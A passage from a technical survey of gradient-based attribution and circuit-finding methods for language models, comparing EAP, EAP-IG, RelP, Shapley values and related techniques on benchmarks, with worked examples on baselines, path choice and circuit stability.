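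The same approach worked on Mixtral, with its 256 experts as the players. When Dixit and colleagues removed the 40 most valuable experts, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from about 65% to zero. Removing the 70 least valuable lowered accuracy by only 14 points, about as much as removing one of the most valuable. They estimated the values from 1,000 random orderings of the experts, which took almost nine days on one GPU, even with the model's weights compressed to four bits each.

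None of these studies directly compares path-integral scores with sampled Shapley values on the same hidden units. The digit classifier is small enough to make this easy, but the comparison would need a different output from the accuracy that Dixit and colleagues measured, which moves in jumps and so has no useful gradient. The raw class scores would make the comparison trivial, because in a network with one hidden layer they are weighted sums of the hidden activations, so IG-activations, the Shapley value and single ablation all agree exactly. The probability of the correct digit would be a better test because it is smooth and the neurons interact in their effect on it. If both methods used a zero baseline, any gap beyond sampling and integration error would come from the difference between scaling the whole layer down and switching its neurons off in random combinations.

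## Comparisons with exact patching and on circuit benchmarks

Researchers can test edge scores by comparing them with the measured effects of patching those edges, or by building a circuit from the highest-scoring edges and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. The two tests often disagree, because a method can misjudge most edges and still find the few that are essential to a circuit.

### Six tasks on GPT-2 small

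Hanna and colleagues ran both tests on EAP and EAP-IG, which averages EAP's gradient over five blends of the two prompts. They also measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small by exact patching and built circuits from those effects, to see how well the gradient methods would do without approximation error. The circuits had 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 when no smaller circuit was faithful. They aimed for at least 85% faithfulness with 1–2% of the edges, roughly 325 to 650.

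| Task | Example prompt and answer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Names | "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to": Mary | Exact patching soon passes 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG stall near 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that": she | Exact patching leads up to 500 edges; all three eventually pass 0.8 |
| Later year | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17": 42 or more | EAP-IG about 0.1 ahead of EAP in small circuits |
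| Capitals | "Tirana, the capital of": Albania | EAP-IG at least 0.2 ahead of EAP at every size |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet": are | EAP fails completely until 1,000 edges; EAP-IG does far better |
| Categories | "diamonds, and other": gems | At 2,000 edges, EAP is halfway there; EAP-IG with the KL divergence is fully faithful |

EAP fails on verb agreement largely because it scores one edge, from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, too low to include in the circuit. That edge is essential for high faithfulness, and the other methods rank it highly.

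On the names task, averaging the gradient still does worse than exact patching when the measure is the margin between the two names, but not when it is the KL divergence. On the categories task, EAP-IG with the KL divergence beats the circuits built from exact effects. This is possible because exact patching measures each edge while all the others are intact, whereas a circuit removes nearly all of them at once. Hanna and colleagues are wary of this result, since the circuit may perform well by leaving out heads that work against the correct answer.

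When the comparison was repeated on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B with 100 examples per task, EAP-IG found the more faithful circuits wherever the two methods visibly differed. Exact patching took too much computation to include, so these results don't show how closely either method matches it in larger models.

### Better circuits without more accurate scores

Hanna and colleagues found only partial support for the idea that EAP-IG succeeds because it estimates the effect of patching more accurately than EAP. The correlation between EAP-IG's scores and the exact effects is above 0.8 on every task, and always higher than EAP's. But its absolute errors are smaller than EAP's by only a tiny fraction of their size, and its ranking of all the edges is worse. EAP-IG's top edges overlap more than EAP's with those from exact patching only within roughly the first 50 places.

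These findings are compatible because the statistics weight edges differently. The few edges with large effects dominate the correlation, while tens of thousands have almost no effect. Hanna and colleagues compared the full rankings using Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs of edges are in the same order in both rankings. Of the 528 million pairs in GPT-2 small, 99.7% don't include any of the top 50 edges. EAP-IG can therefore score worse on the full ranking by misordering edges that no one would put in a circuit.

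The large absolute errors are also unsurprising, because EAP-IG averages over states that no single patch creates. EAP-IG is better than EAP at the top of the ranking, which matters most for finding a circuit. It offers little improvement over EAP for predicting the effect of patching a particular edge.

Earlier studies often judged a method by how many components its circuit shared with one that researchers had found by hand. This overlap is a poor substitute for running the circuit to measure its faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit that includes 90% of the hand-found components for the names task has a faithfulness of zero, and the equivalent circuit for the later-year task reaches 51%. Across tasks, overlap and faithfulness rise together, with a correlation of 0.86 for components, but moderate overlap does little to predict faithfulness. The circuits for capitals and categories have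 an overlap of 0.58, and the categories circuit recovers 61% of the behaviour on capitals, while the capitals circuit recovers only 20% on categories.

### Where a single gradient fails

Marks and colleagues compared the single gradient and their ten-step integral with the exact effects of patching learned features. Both gave reasonable estimates in most of the network, but the single gradient tended to underestimate effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Integrating improved the estimates there considerably. This is consistent with EAP's failure on verb agreement, where it missed the edge into the first MLP block.

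Kramár and colleagues traced false negatives to two causes. One is saturation in attention. Suppose a head gives 99% of its attention to one word and 1% to another. The slope of the attention weight with respect to the difference between their scores is $0.99\times0.01\approx0.01$, so the gradient-based estimate of the effect of changing a score is small, even though a patch can change the score enough to move the attention elsewhere. Their correction, part of a method called AtP*, recomputes the attention weights for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation after that.

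The other cause is cancellation. A unit may raise the output by 1.0 directly and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by a ninth, the estimated total is zero. AtP* repeats the backward pass while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, then averages the absolute values of the results, so opposing effects are less likely to cancel.

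GIM, which Edin and colleagues introduced in 2026, treats attention saturation more simply. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but halves the attention scores when computing the gradient, as if the head had spread its attention more evenly. In the example above, this raises the slope from about 0.01 to about 0.04. The result is not the gradient of the actual network, so the case for using GIM depends on how well it performs.

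### RelP and the half rule

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changed the backward pass more thoroughly. Its method, relevance patching, takes its rules from the older layer-wise relevance propagation. Like attribution patching, it multiplies a unit's change in activation by a coefficient from one backward pass. To compute the coefficient, it treats the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants, writes each activation function as the input times a factor, and holds that factor constant too. Wherever the network multiplies two signals, as in a gated MLP, it halves the gradient.

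The first test used 100 prompt pairs from the names task and eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching, and RelP had 0.956. RelP also did much better on the residual stream, with smaller gains on attention outputs. Changing the backward pass can therefore repair a bad gradient estimate, but the test didn't include integrated gradients, so we can't tell from it whether this works better than averaging along a path.

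The reason for the half rule becomes clear when all the inputs to an operation double. If the output grows by a factor of $2^k$, and a similar rule holds for every other scale, then Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=k\,f(x).$$

Multiplying activations by gradients therefore preserves the total credit only when $k=1$.

| Operation | Output when all inputs double | Sum of activation × gradient |
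|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Unchanged | 0 |
| Linear map | Doubles | The output |
| Product of two signals | Quadruples | Twice the output |

Freezing the divisor makes normalisation linear, so the credit no longer vanishes there. Halving the gradient at a product removes the double counting, which could otherwise give a signal that passed through three gated layers in a row eight times its proper credit.

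For a product $gu$ with both signals starting from zero, the half rule gives the same equal split as integrated gradients and the Shapley value, without steps along a path. The rule also works when one earlier unit feeds both signals. If that unit has an activation of 3 and the network squares it, ablating the unit to zero removes an output of 9. The half rule also gives 9, while the plain gradient times the activation gives 18.

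The half rule relies on a zero baseline to restore completeness. Suppose a contrasting prompt gives $g=1$ and $u=1$, and the original prompt gives $g=2$ and $u=3$. The product rises by 5, of which the Shapley value assigns 2 to $g$ and 3 to $u$. RelP multiplies the changes of 1 and 2 by the halved gradients, 1.5 and 1, so its credits add up to only 3.5. With paired prompts, RelP is therefore a useful but incomplete estimate. The half rule also can't explain the large improvement on GPT-2 Large, whose MLP blocks have no gates, so that improvement must come from the frozen terms.

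Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits for verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits matched the faithfulness of those found with ten-step integrated gradients when the units were learned features, and were more faithful when the units were neurons. RelP needed one backward pass per prompt pair.

In their 2026 paper on the neuron basis, Arora and colleagues extended the comparison to Llama 3.1 8B. They scored units on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four kinds of verb agreement and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs. Using the neurons inside each MLP block instead of the coordinates of the block's output made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing IG-activations with RelP reduced them further, so that about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. The circuits also had nearly perfect completeness, measured by ablating the circuit and checking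 that the behaviour disappears.

RelP did not help with learned features of the residual stream. For neurons, it kept its lead even when the researchers dropped the contrasting prompts and used a zero baseline. For connections between neurons, a version of RelP that counts only direct effects did better than IG-inputs and kept over 80% of the behaviour with about a tenth of the candidate edges.

Arora and colleagues also studied what the selected neurons do when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. RelP selected 257 neurons, and the researchers sorted 23 of them into six groups by their apparent roles, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say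 a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases. These interventions are good evidence that the neurons matter, but the experiment did not compare them with neurons chosen by integrated gradients.

### Two scores for a circuit-finding method

Studies that use different tasks, circuit sizes and measures are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which standardizes all three. Its tasks cover names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. Its models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each tested only on tasks it can do.

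For each method, the benchmark builds circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit containing a fraction $k$ of the edges. The two scores are

$$\text{performance}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk,\qquad \text{error}=\int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk.$$

Mueller and colleagues call these the integrated circuit performance ratio and the integrated circuit-model distance. If every circuit behaves exactly like the whole model, the ratio is 1 and the distance is 0. If every circuit prefers the right answer twice as strongly as the model does, the ratio rises to 2 and the distance to 1. A method can therefore get a high ratio by finding the parts of the model that favour the right answer, but to get a low distance it must also include the parts that work against it.

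Random circuits have an error of about 0.75 and a performance of about 0.25, because they do almost nothing until they include more than half the edges. This also shows that the scores depend mainly on large circuits, since circuits with more than 10% of the edges account for 90% of the area under the curve. In GPT-2 small, 10% is 3,249 edges, well above the sizes Hanna and colleagues were aiming for.

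The table averages the benchmark's published results for each model, counting addition and subtraction as one task. Lower error and higher performance are better.

| Model (tasks) | Error: EAP | Error: EAP-IG, inputs | Error: EAP-IG, activations | Performance: EAP | Performance: EAP-IG, inputs | Performance: EAP-IG, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (1) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.82 |
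| Qwen-2.5 (2) | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Gemma-2 (3) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.29 | 2.12 | 1.78 |
| Llama-3.1 (5) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.23 | 0.94 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with interpolated inputs is the best method on average. The performance scores support this for every model, but the error scores are less clear. On Llama, the largest model, the plain gradient (EAP) has the lowest average error, and interpolating activations doubles it. Most of that difference comes from the science questions, where the errors are 0.30 and 0.37 with interpolated activations, compared with 0.11 and 0.18 for EAP. A path that takes five times as many backward passes may therefore not be worthwhile when the aim is to reproduce a large model's behaviour.

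Exact patching was fast enough to run in only a few settings. On the names task, it had the lowest error on GPT-2 small, 0.02, but on Qwen its error was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG with inputs. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model whose true circuit they knew. They measured how well each method separated the edges in that circuit from the others, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Exact patching scored 0.28, compared with 0.73 for EAP, 0.71 for EAP-IG with inputs and 0.81 for EAP-IG with activations. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was slow, which may explain part of its low score. They also note that the effect of ablating one edge may be a poor guide to the effect of ablating many together.

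### The 2025 shared task

A public competition later the same year produced several improvements on these methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight circuit-finding methods from three teams. For most of these methods, the teams kept the existing gradient scores and looked for better ways to use them.

Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. They also used EAP-IG scores as a starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to remove. Compared with EAP-IG with inputs, combining all these methods raised the performance score for names from 1.85 to 2.43 on GPT-2 small and from 1.63 to 1.88 on Qwen. The score for multiple-choice questions rose only from 1.16 to 1.19.

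Nikankin and colleagues improved the selection of edges. An edge's EAP-IG score can be positive in one sample of prompts and negative in another, so they resampled the data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. They also fixed the proportion of positive edges and replaced the greedy search with an exact optimisation. Their method's errors were among the lowest in most settings, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama its error was 0.45, far higher than EAP's 0.09.

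Brunello and colleagues scored complete routes from input to output instead of single edges. This worked well on the names task for GPT-2 small (2.24) but badly on the same task for Qwen (0.35). The best method for one model can be nearly useless for another, which is a good reason to distrust results from GPT-2 small alone.

### Learning the ranking

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, published in September 2026, Arora and colleagues train a ranking directly. Every unit or edge has a score, and each training step has four parts:

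1. Draw a random number $k$ of units to keep.
2. Turn the scores into gates between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$, with higher scores giving more open gates.
3. Run the model with every unit gated between its current and contrasting values.
4. Adjust the scores to increase the model's preference for the correct answer.

The result is a single ranking from which a circuit of any size can be taken. On the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a private test set, the edge version had an average performance of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry.

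The first step of plain gradient descent provably gives, on average, integrated gradients over the gates minus their mean, with two qualifications. The result holds up to an error that shrinks as the number of units grows, and the points on the path are weighted by $6t(1-t)$, so the middle counts more than the ends. For an output that needs all three of its units, this weighting gives each unit 0.3 instead of ⅓ before the mean is subtracted. Drawing $k$ differently would make the weights equal. Subtracting the mean leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the scores sum to zero, so completeness is lost at the first step.

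The table shows average results on the benchmark's validation data when the units are whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues introduce compactness as a second measure. It records how often the circuit scores the right answer above the alternative, regardless of the margin, and gives small circuits much more weight. The averages for exact ablation are calculated from their results for each task.

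| Method | Performance | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |
| The same with learning switched off | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
| IG-inputs, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Exact ablation, one unit at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Conductance, 5 steps | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| IG-inputs, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Single gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 |

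Without learning, the gates presumably stay equal throughout, so the method only accumulates the path integral. It then performs about as well as ten-step IG-inputs. Training produces the rest of the gain by moving the method away from integrated gradients.

Matryoshka Attribution is far ahead on performance but barely ahead of IG-inputs on compactness. Its training draws circuit sizes uniformly and raises the margin for the correct answer, so it optimizes nearly the same quantity as the benchmark's performance score. This is a legitimate way to find strong circuits, but it means a large lead on that score is to be expected.

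AttnLRP and GIM match ten-step IG-inputs on performance with a single backward pass. RelP does much worse, although Arora and colleagues call it the best attribution method on the same benchmark in their neuron paper. Both results may be right, because the benchmark has two scores and can test units of several sizes. One likely weakness of RelP here is that it freezes attention weights, so a unit that only affects where a later head attends gets no credit. Allowing the ordinary gradient through the attention weights raises RelP's performance to 0.85, and AttnLRP reaches 1.32 by extending the half rule to them. The corrections in AtP* made little difference, with scores within 0.03 of the simpler version's in all eight settings where both have results.

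These experiments also provide the best available comparison of conductance with IG-inputs. Their average scores, 0.83 and 0.82, seem to support Arora and colleagues' report of strong agreement, but the methods agree less consistently on single tasks. Their scores are within 0.03 of each other in seven of the twelve settings, though in two of those seven neither method does better than a random ranking. On Llama, conductance scores 0.62 for names, compared with 0.39 for IG-inputs, but only 0.26 for addition, compared with 0.48. IG-inputs is a fair substitute when averaging over many tasks, but a careful study of one task should compute conductance, which takes the same number of passes.

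### A good ranking and a correct credit

None of these tests compares a score with a Shapley value. Exact patching measures only one marginal contribution per edge, and the benchmark runs only one nested series of ten circuits. Correct Shapley values can also produce a worse circuit than incorrect ones.

Suppose a network has three units, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each either 0 or 1, and its output is $\max(a,b)+0.4c$, so $a$ and $b$ are interchangeable. The Shapley values are 0.5 for $a$ and $b$ and 0.4 for $c$. Ranking by these values puts $a$ and $b$ first, although once one is included, the other adds nothing.

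| Ranking | Faithfulness with 1 unit | With 2 units | With 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value: $a$, $b$, $c$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Single ablation: $c$, $a$, $b$ | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| Best possible: $a$, $c$, $b$ | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

A method that gave $b$ no credit would find the best circuit at every size and so score well on the benchmark, even though a fair division would give $b$ some credit. Real networks contain many such backups, so this is unlikely to be rare.

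Rankings also ignore the size of the credits. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same circuits as scores of 0.51 and 0.49. The averaged scores in the shared task illustrate this, since they improved the circuits for names even though they mix estimates of different quantities and correspond to no single game. A performance score of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favour the correct answer several times more strongly than the model itself does, because they leave out parts that oppose that answer. The Shapley value would give those parts negative credit, and an account of the whole model has to include them.

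## Experiments that vary the path, the baseline and the number of steps

An analyst computing a path integral has to choose how many gradients to average, which path to follow, which baseline to use and which prompts to include. Benchmarks usually fix these choices for each method, so a ranking of methods may not show how much the scores depend on the choices.

### How many steps a circuit needs

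Hanna and colleagues ran EAP-IG with nine step counts from 2 to 50 on the names, later-year and gender-bias tasks. The later-year circuits were unfaithful with two steps, but with three or more, the circuits were about equally faithful on all three tasks. The researchers chose five steps to leave a margin for error, far fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended in 2017.

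They offer two explanations. Finding a circuit may not require an accurate integral. Also, two similar prompts probably produce similar activations, so the gradient is likely to change less along the path between them than along the path from a black image to a photograph.

To see how the first explanation could work, suppose three edges contribute 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 to a sum $s$, and the output is $\min(s,1)$. As the three contributions grow proportionally from zero, the output rises for the first 42% of the path and then stays at 1.

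| Steps | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Edge 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Exact integral | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

With seven steps the total is 31% too low, but the three edges are in the right order because they share the same gradient and therefore its error. Extra steps can change the ranking of edges that saturate at different points, because their errors differ.

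Where on the path gradients are taken can matter more than how many are taken. Hanna and colleagues found better circuits by averaging the gradients at the original and contrasting prompts than by using two-step EAP-IG, which also takes two backward passes but never reaches the contrasting end of the path. Five-step EAP-IG beat this two-point average only on verb agreement. In the example above, the contrasting end is on the slope, so the two-point average ranks the edges correctly, while two-step EAP-IG scores them all zero.

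Five steps are not always enough. In Arora and colleagues' benchmark results for whole heads and MLP blocks, going from five steps to ten raised the average performance of IG-inputs by more than half. Checking completeness can't show whether there are too few steps, because IG-inputs and EAP-IG don't satisfy completeness at any number of steps. A better check is to double the number of steps and see whether the circuit changes.

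### Bending the path around flat regions

Changing the path made little difference in some of Hanna and colleagues' tests. EAP-IG did roughly as well as the much slower method that interpolates activations. On every task except the names task, EAP-IG did better than the method that mixes all the components' outputs at once.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that a straight path wastes steps. For one edge on the names task, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method, EAP-GP, chooses each step using the model's own gradient. Let $\gamma_j$ be the activations after $j$ steps, $G(\gamma_j)$ the model's output there and $G(x')$ its output on the contrasting prompt. Starting from the original activations, the path follows

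$$\gamma_{j+1}=\gamma_j-\frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert},\qquad g_j=\nabla\,\lVert G(\gamma_j)-G(x')\rVert^2 .$$

Each step moves the activations a distance of 1 in the direction that most quickly brings the output towards the contrasting output. EAP-GP then averages the gradients at these points and multiplies by the change in the source's output, as EAP-IG does.

This rule follows the gradient, so it cannot leave a flat region. For $\min(x,1)$ at $x=2$, $g_j$ is zero and the next step is undefined. Where the gradient is small but not zero, dividing it by its length still gives a full-sized step, in a direction that may be noisy. The path may also never reach the contrasting activations, because many different activations can produce the same output.

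Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report better circuits on all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues used. The table shows their results for circuits with 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges.

| Method | Faithfulness, names | Faithfulness, later year | Time, names |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

The gain of 17.7 points on the names task is large, but Zhang and colleagues used the margin between the two names as their measure. EAP-IG is weak on this task with that measure but not with the KL divergence, so their result doesn't show whether bending the path helps more than changing the measure would.

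They also found that four or five steps were enough and that more steps sometimes made the circuits less faithful. An approximation to a fixed integral should converge as the steps get smaller, but under the published rule every step has length 1, so adding steps lengthens the path instead.

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, got the opposite result in a pilot experiment with two versions of GPT-2 small, one further trained in the ordinary way and the other further trained to resist small disturbances to its word embeddings. The score was the area under the curve of faithfulness against the logarithm of circuit size. On the names task, EAP-GP scored −0.97 and EAP-IG scored 0.87 on the standard model, compared with −0.70 and 0.60 on the robust model.

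A perfect circuit at every size would score about 10.4, so EAP-IG did badly here too. On the standard model, its circuits of up to 64 edges had negative faithfulness, meaning they did worse than the whole model on the contrasting prompt. Selecting edges greedily to keep the circuits connected helped EAP-IG more than EAP-GP, so disconnected circuits don't explain the gap.

The pilot is not a faithful replication. Elimadi had no public code, computed one shared path at the model's input instead of a path for each component, and could not rule out a bug. Elimadi also made the contrasting prompts by swapping the two names, whereas Zhang and colleagues introduced a third name. It is unclear from these two results whether EAP-GP's advantage holds outside the original experiments.

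### Unfamiliar inputs along the path

An interpolated input may be unlike anything the network normally processes, yet its gradient counts as much as one near the actual input. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, isolated this effect using functions of two inputs. They moved a small bump in the function around the origin and recorded the credits at $(1,1)$, which was always far from the bump. The integrated-gradients credits changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight path.

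The bump leaves the output at both ends of the path almost unchanged, so by completeness it can barely affect the total credit, but it does change how the two inputs share that credit. When the bump lies just to one side of the path, the function slopes across the path, and one input gains the credit that the other loses. When the bump lies on the other side, the other input gains instead.

Murphy and Shrestha's alternative, Reveal-IG, replaces the single point with a probability distribution that starts broad and narrows around the actual input. For images, each pixel value has a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and both change along the path. If $G$ is the average output over the distribution and a dot marks a rate of change along the path, the credit is

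$$a_i=\int_0^1\bigl(\dot\mu_i\,\partial_{\mu_i}G+\dot\sigma_i\,\partial_{\sigma_i}G\bigr)\,dt.$$

These credits add up to the change in the average output. The averaging weakened the bump's influence but didn't remove it. On ImageNet photographs, Reveal-IG ranked first or second on every reported measure with two classifiers, using 50 steps and ten samples per step. Images with independent noise in every pixel aren't natural photographs either, so the method still uses unfamiliar images but spreads its calculations over many of them.

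For hidden units, the random ablations behind the Shapley value form a path of distributions as each unit's probability of staying intact rises from 0 to 1. Activations along this path may be unlike those the network normally produces, as may those along the straight line used by IG-activations.

In language models, a point between two word embeddings usually doesn't correspond to any word. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compared 20-step integrated gradients with a single gradient times the input. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The table shows the average fall; a larger fall means the method found more influential tokens.

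| Model | Passage completion: gradient | Passage completion: IG | Translation: gradient | Translation: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 1.56 | 0.69 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.34 |

Integrating did clearly worse in six of the twelve comparisons and clearly better in one. Misleading gradients at unnatural embeddings could explain this. The test could also explain it, because it removes only a few tokens, which favours a gradient taken at the actual input, as in the Inception experiment.

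EAP-IG probably produces fewer unnatural embeddings. In Hanna and colleagues' version of the names task, the two prompts differ in a single name, so the path blends embeddings only at that position. A path from a zero or padding input would change the embedding of every token.

### Zero, mean or contrasting input

The choice of baseline determines which part of a unit's activation receives credit. For example, suppose the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", the contrast prompt is "The Louvre is in", and the output is the sum of three units. Each unit's credit is then its activation minus its baseline value.

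| Unit responds to | Activation | Credit from zero | Credit from the mean | Credit from the Louvre prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any English text | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Landmarks | 4 | 4 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Rome | 3 | 3 | 2.9 | 3 |

In this example, the average activation over English text is 5 for the first unit and 0.1 for the other two. A zero baseline credits the units for their full activation, while a mean baseline credits them only for how far their activation on this prompt departs from the average. Using the contrasting prompt as the baseline limits the credit to what distinguishes Rome from Paris. All three answers are valid, but circuits found with different baselines may differ.

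Apollo Research points out that zero and mean baselines can also be inconsistent between layers. Suppose a unit $x$ is equally often 0 and 2, and the next layer computes $y=x^2$. The mean of $x$ is 1 and the mean of $y$ is 2, but setting $x$ to its mean gives $y=1$. When $x=2$, the credit passed from $x$ to $y$ is $4-1=3$, although $y$ is only 2 above its own mean. A zero baseline has the same problem with a sigmoid, which outputs ½ when its input is 0. Using a contrasting prompt as the baseline avoids this inconsistency because all its activations come from one run of the network.

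The common recommendation to pick a baseline where the output is near zero rarely identifies a single one. Liu and colleagues' 2023 paper on baselines built from random coalitions gives a cubic function that equals zero at three points. With two inputs, the choice between such points can determine which input gets the credit. For $F=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the baselines $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ all have an output of zero, but integrated gradients gives $x_1$ half, all or none of the credit, respectively.

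Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how the baseline changes EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They report overlap as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. On the later-year task, using contrasting prompts as the baseline produced a circuit of 16 edges, and using mean activations produced one of 28. Their overlap is 0.571, or 16/28, so the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger. On verb agreement, the two circuits have 25 and 24 edges and share 24.

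Using a separate mean for each word position changed the results more. On the later-year task, the circuit found this way had 33 edges, only 14 of which were also in the ordinary-mean circuit. Its predictions differed from the whole model's on 41% of prompts, compared with 19% for the ordinary-mean circuit.

The names results are harder to interpret. The contrasting-prompt and position-by-position circuits share two of their 11 distinct edges, but their outputs differ from the model's on 69% and 82% of prompts, respectively. Every method that used contrasting prompts had the same 69% error, whether its circuit had three edges or twelve. Circuits this small may do little more than an empty one, and if so, we can't infer much about working circuits from their lack of overlap.

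Hanna and colleagues expected mean ablation to give results similar to activation patching, and results with the ordinary mean support this on two of these three tasks. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their zero-ablation tests with mean ablation. Circuits also changed with the size of the contrast when Méloux and colleagues made contrasting inputs by adding different amounts of noise to GPT-2 small's embeddings.

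### Different prompts, different circuits

EAP-IG has no random component, so the same model, prompts and settings give the same scores, but new prompts can change them. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the exact effect of patching an edge had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

An average can be reliable despite this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the typical error to a tenth of the mean. But many edges have nearly equal averages, and small errors can move them across the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit.

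To test the circuits themselves, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples from the original prompts, with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. They also ran it on newly generated datasets. The table shows the average overlap between pairs of circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap samples | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Names, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 |
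| Later year, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 |

An overlap of 0.39 means that two circuits of equal size share about 56% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 under bootstrap resampling for calling a circuit stable, and only the verb-agreement circuit in GPT-2 small meets this threshold.

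The difference between the columns is suspicious because a bootstrap sample is meant to imitate a new sample of the same size. On the names task, the Llama circuits also disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs but only 15% in the runs with new datasets. The two sets of runs probably differed in more than their prompts, so the bootstrap figures may overstate how unstable a good circuit is.

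Circuits still shared some structure when Méloux and colleagues varied the data, estimator, baseline and other settings together. Across 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The edge from the eleventh MLP block to the output appeared in 92% of the circuits.

The size of the units also affects how consistent circuits are across examples. Li and Subramani found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task by taking the top 10% of units. They then measured the share of a typical example's circuit made up of units that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples. With EAP-IG, the median over five models and six tasks was 88.6% for attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% for individual neurons.

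The consistent components were not specific to their tasks. Ablating the circuit for a different task lowered accuracy almost as much as ablating a task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, whereas EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so at this level changing the attribution method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific. Ablating the few recurring neurons often did substantial damage, so low consistency doesn't mean that those neurons are unimportant.

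### Averaging credits over prompts

Positive and negative credits can cancel when an analyst averages over prompts. In the example below, the output rises by 2 on both prompts, but unit $a$ has positive credit on one and negative credit on the other.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit $a$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit $b$ | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.24 |
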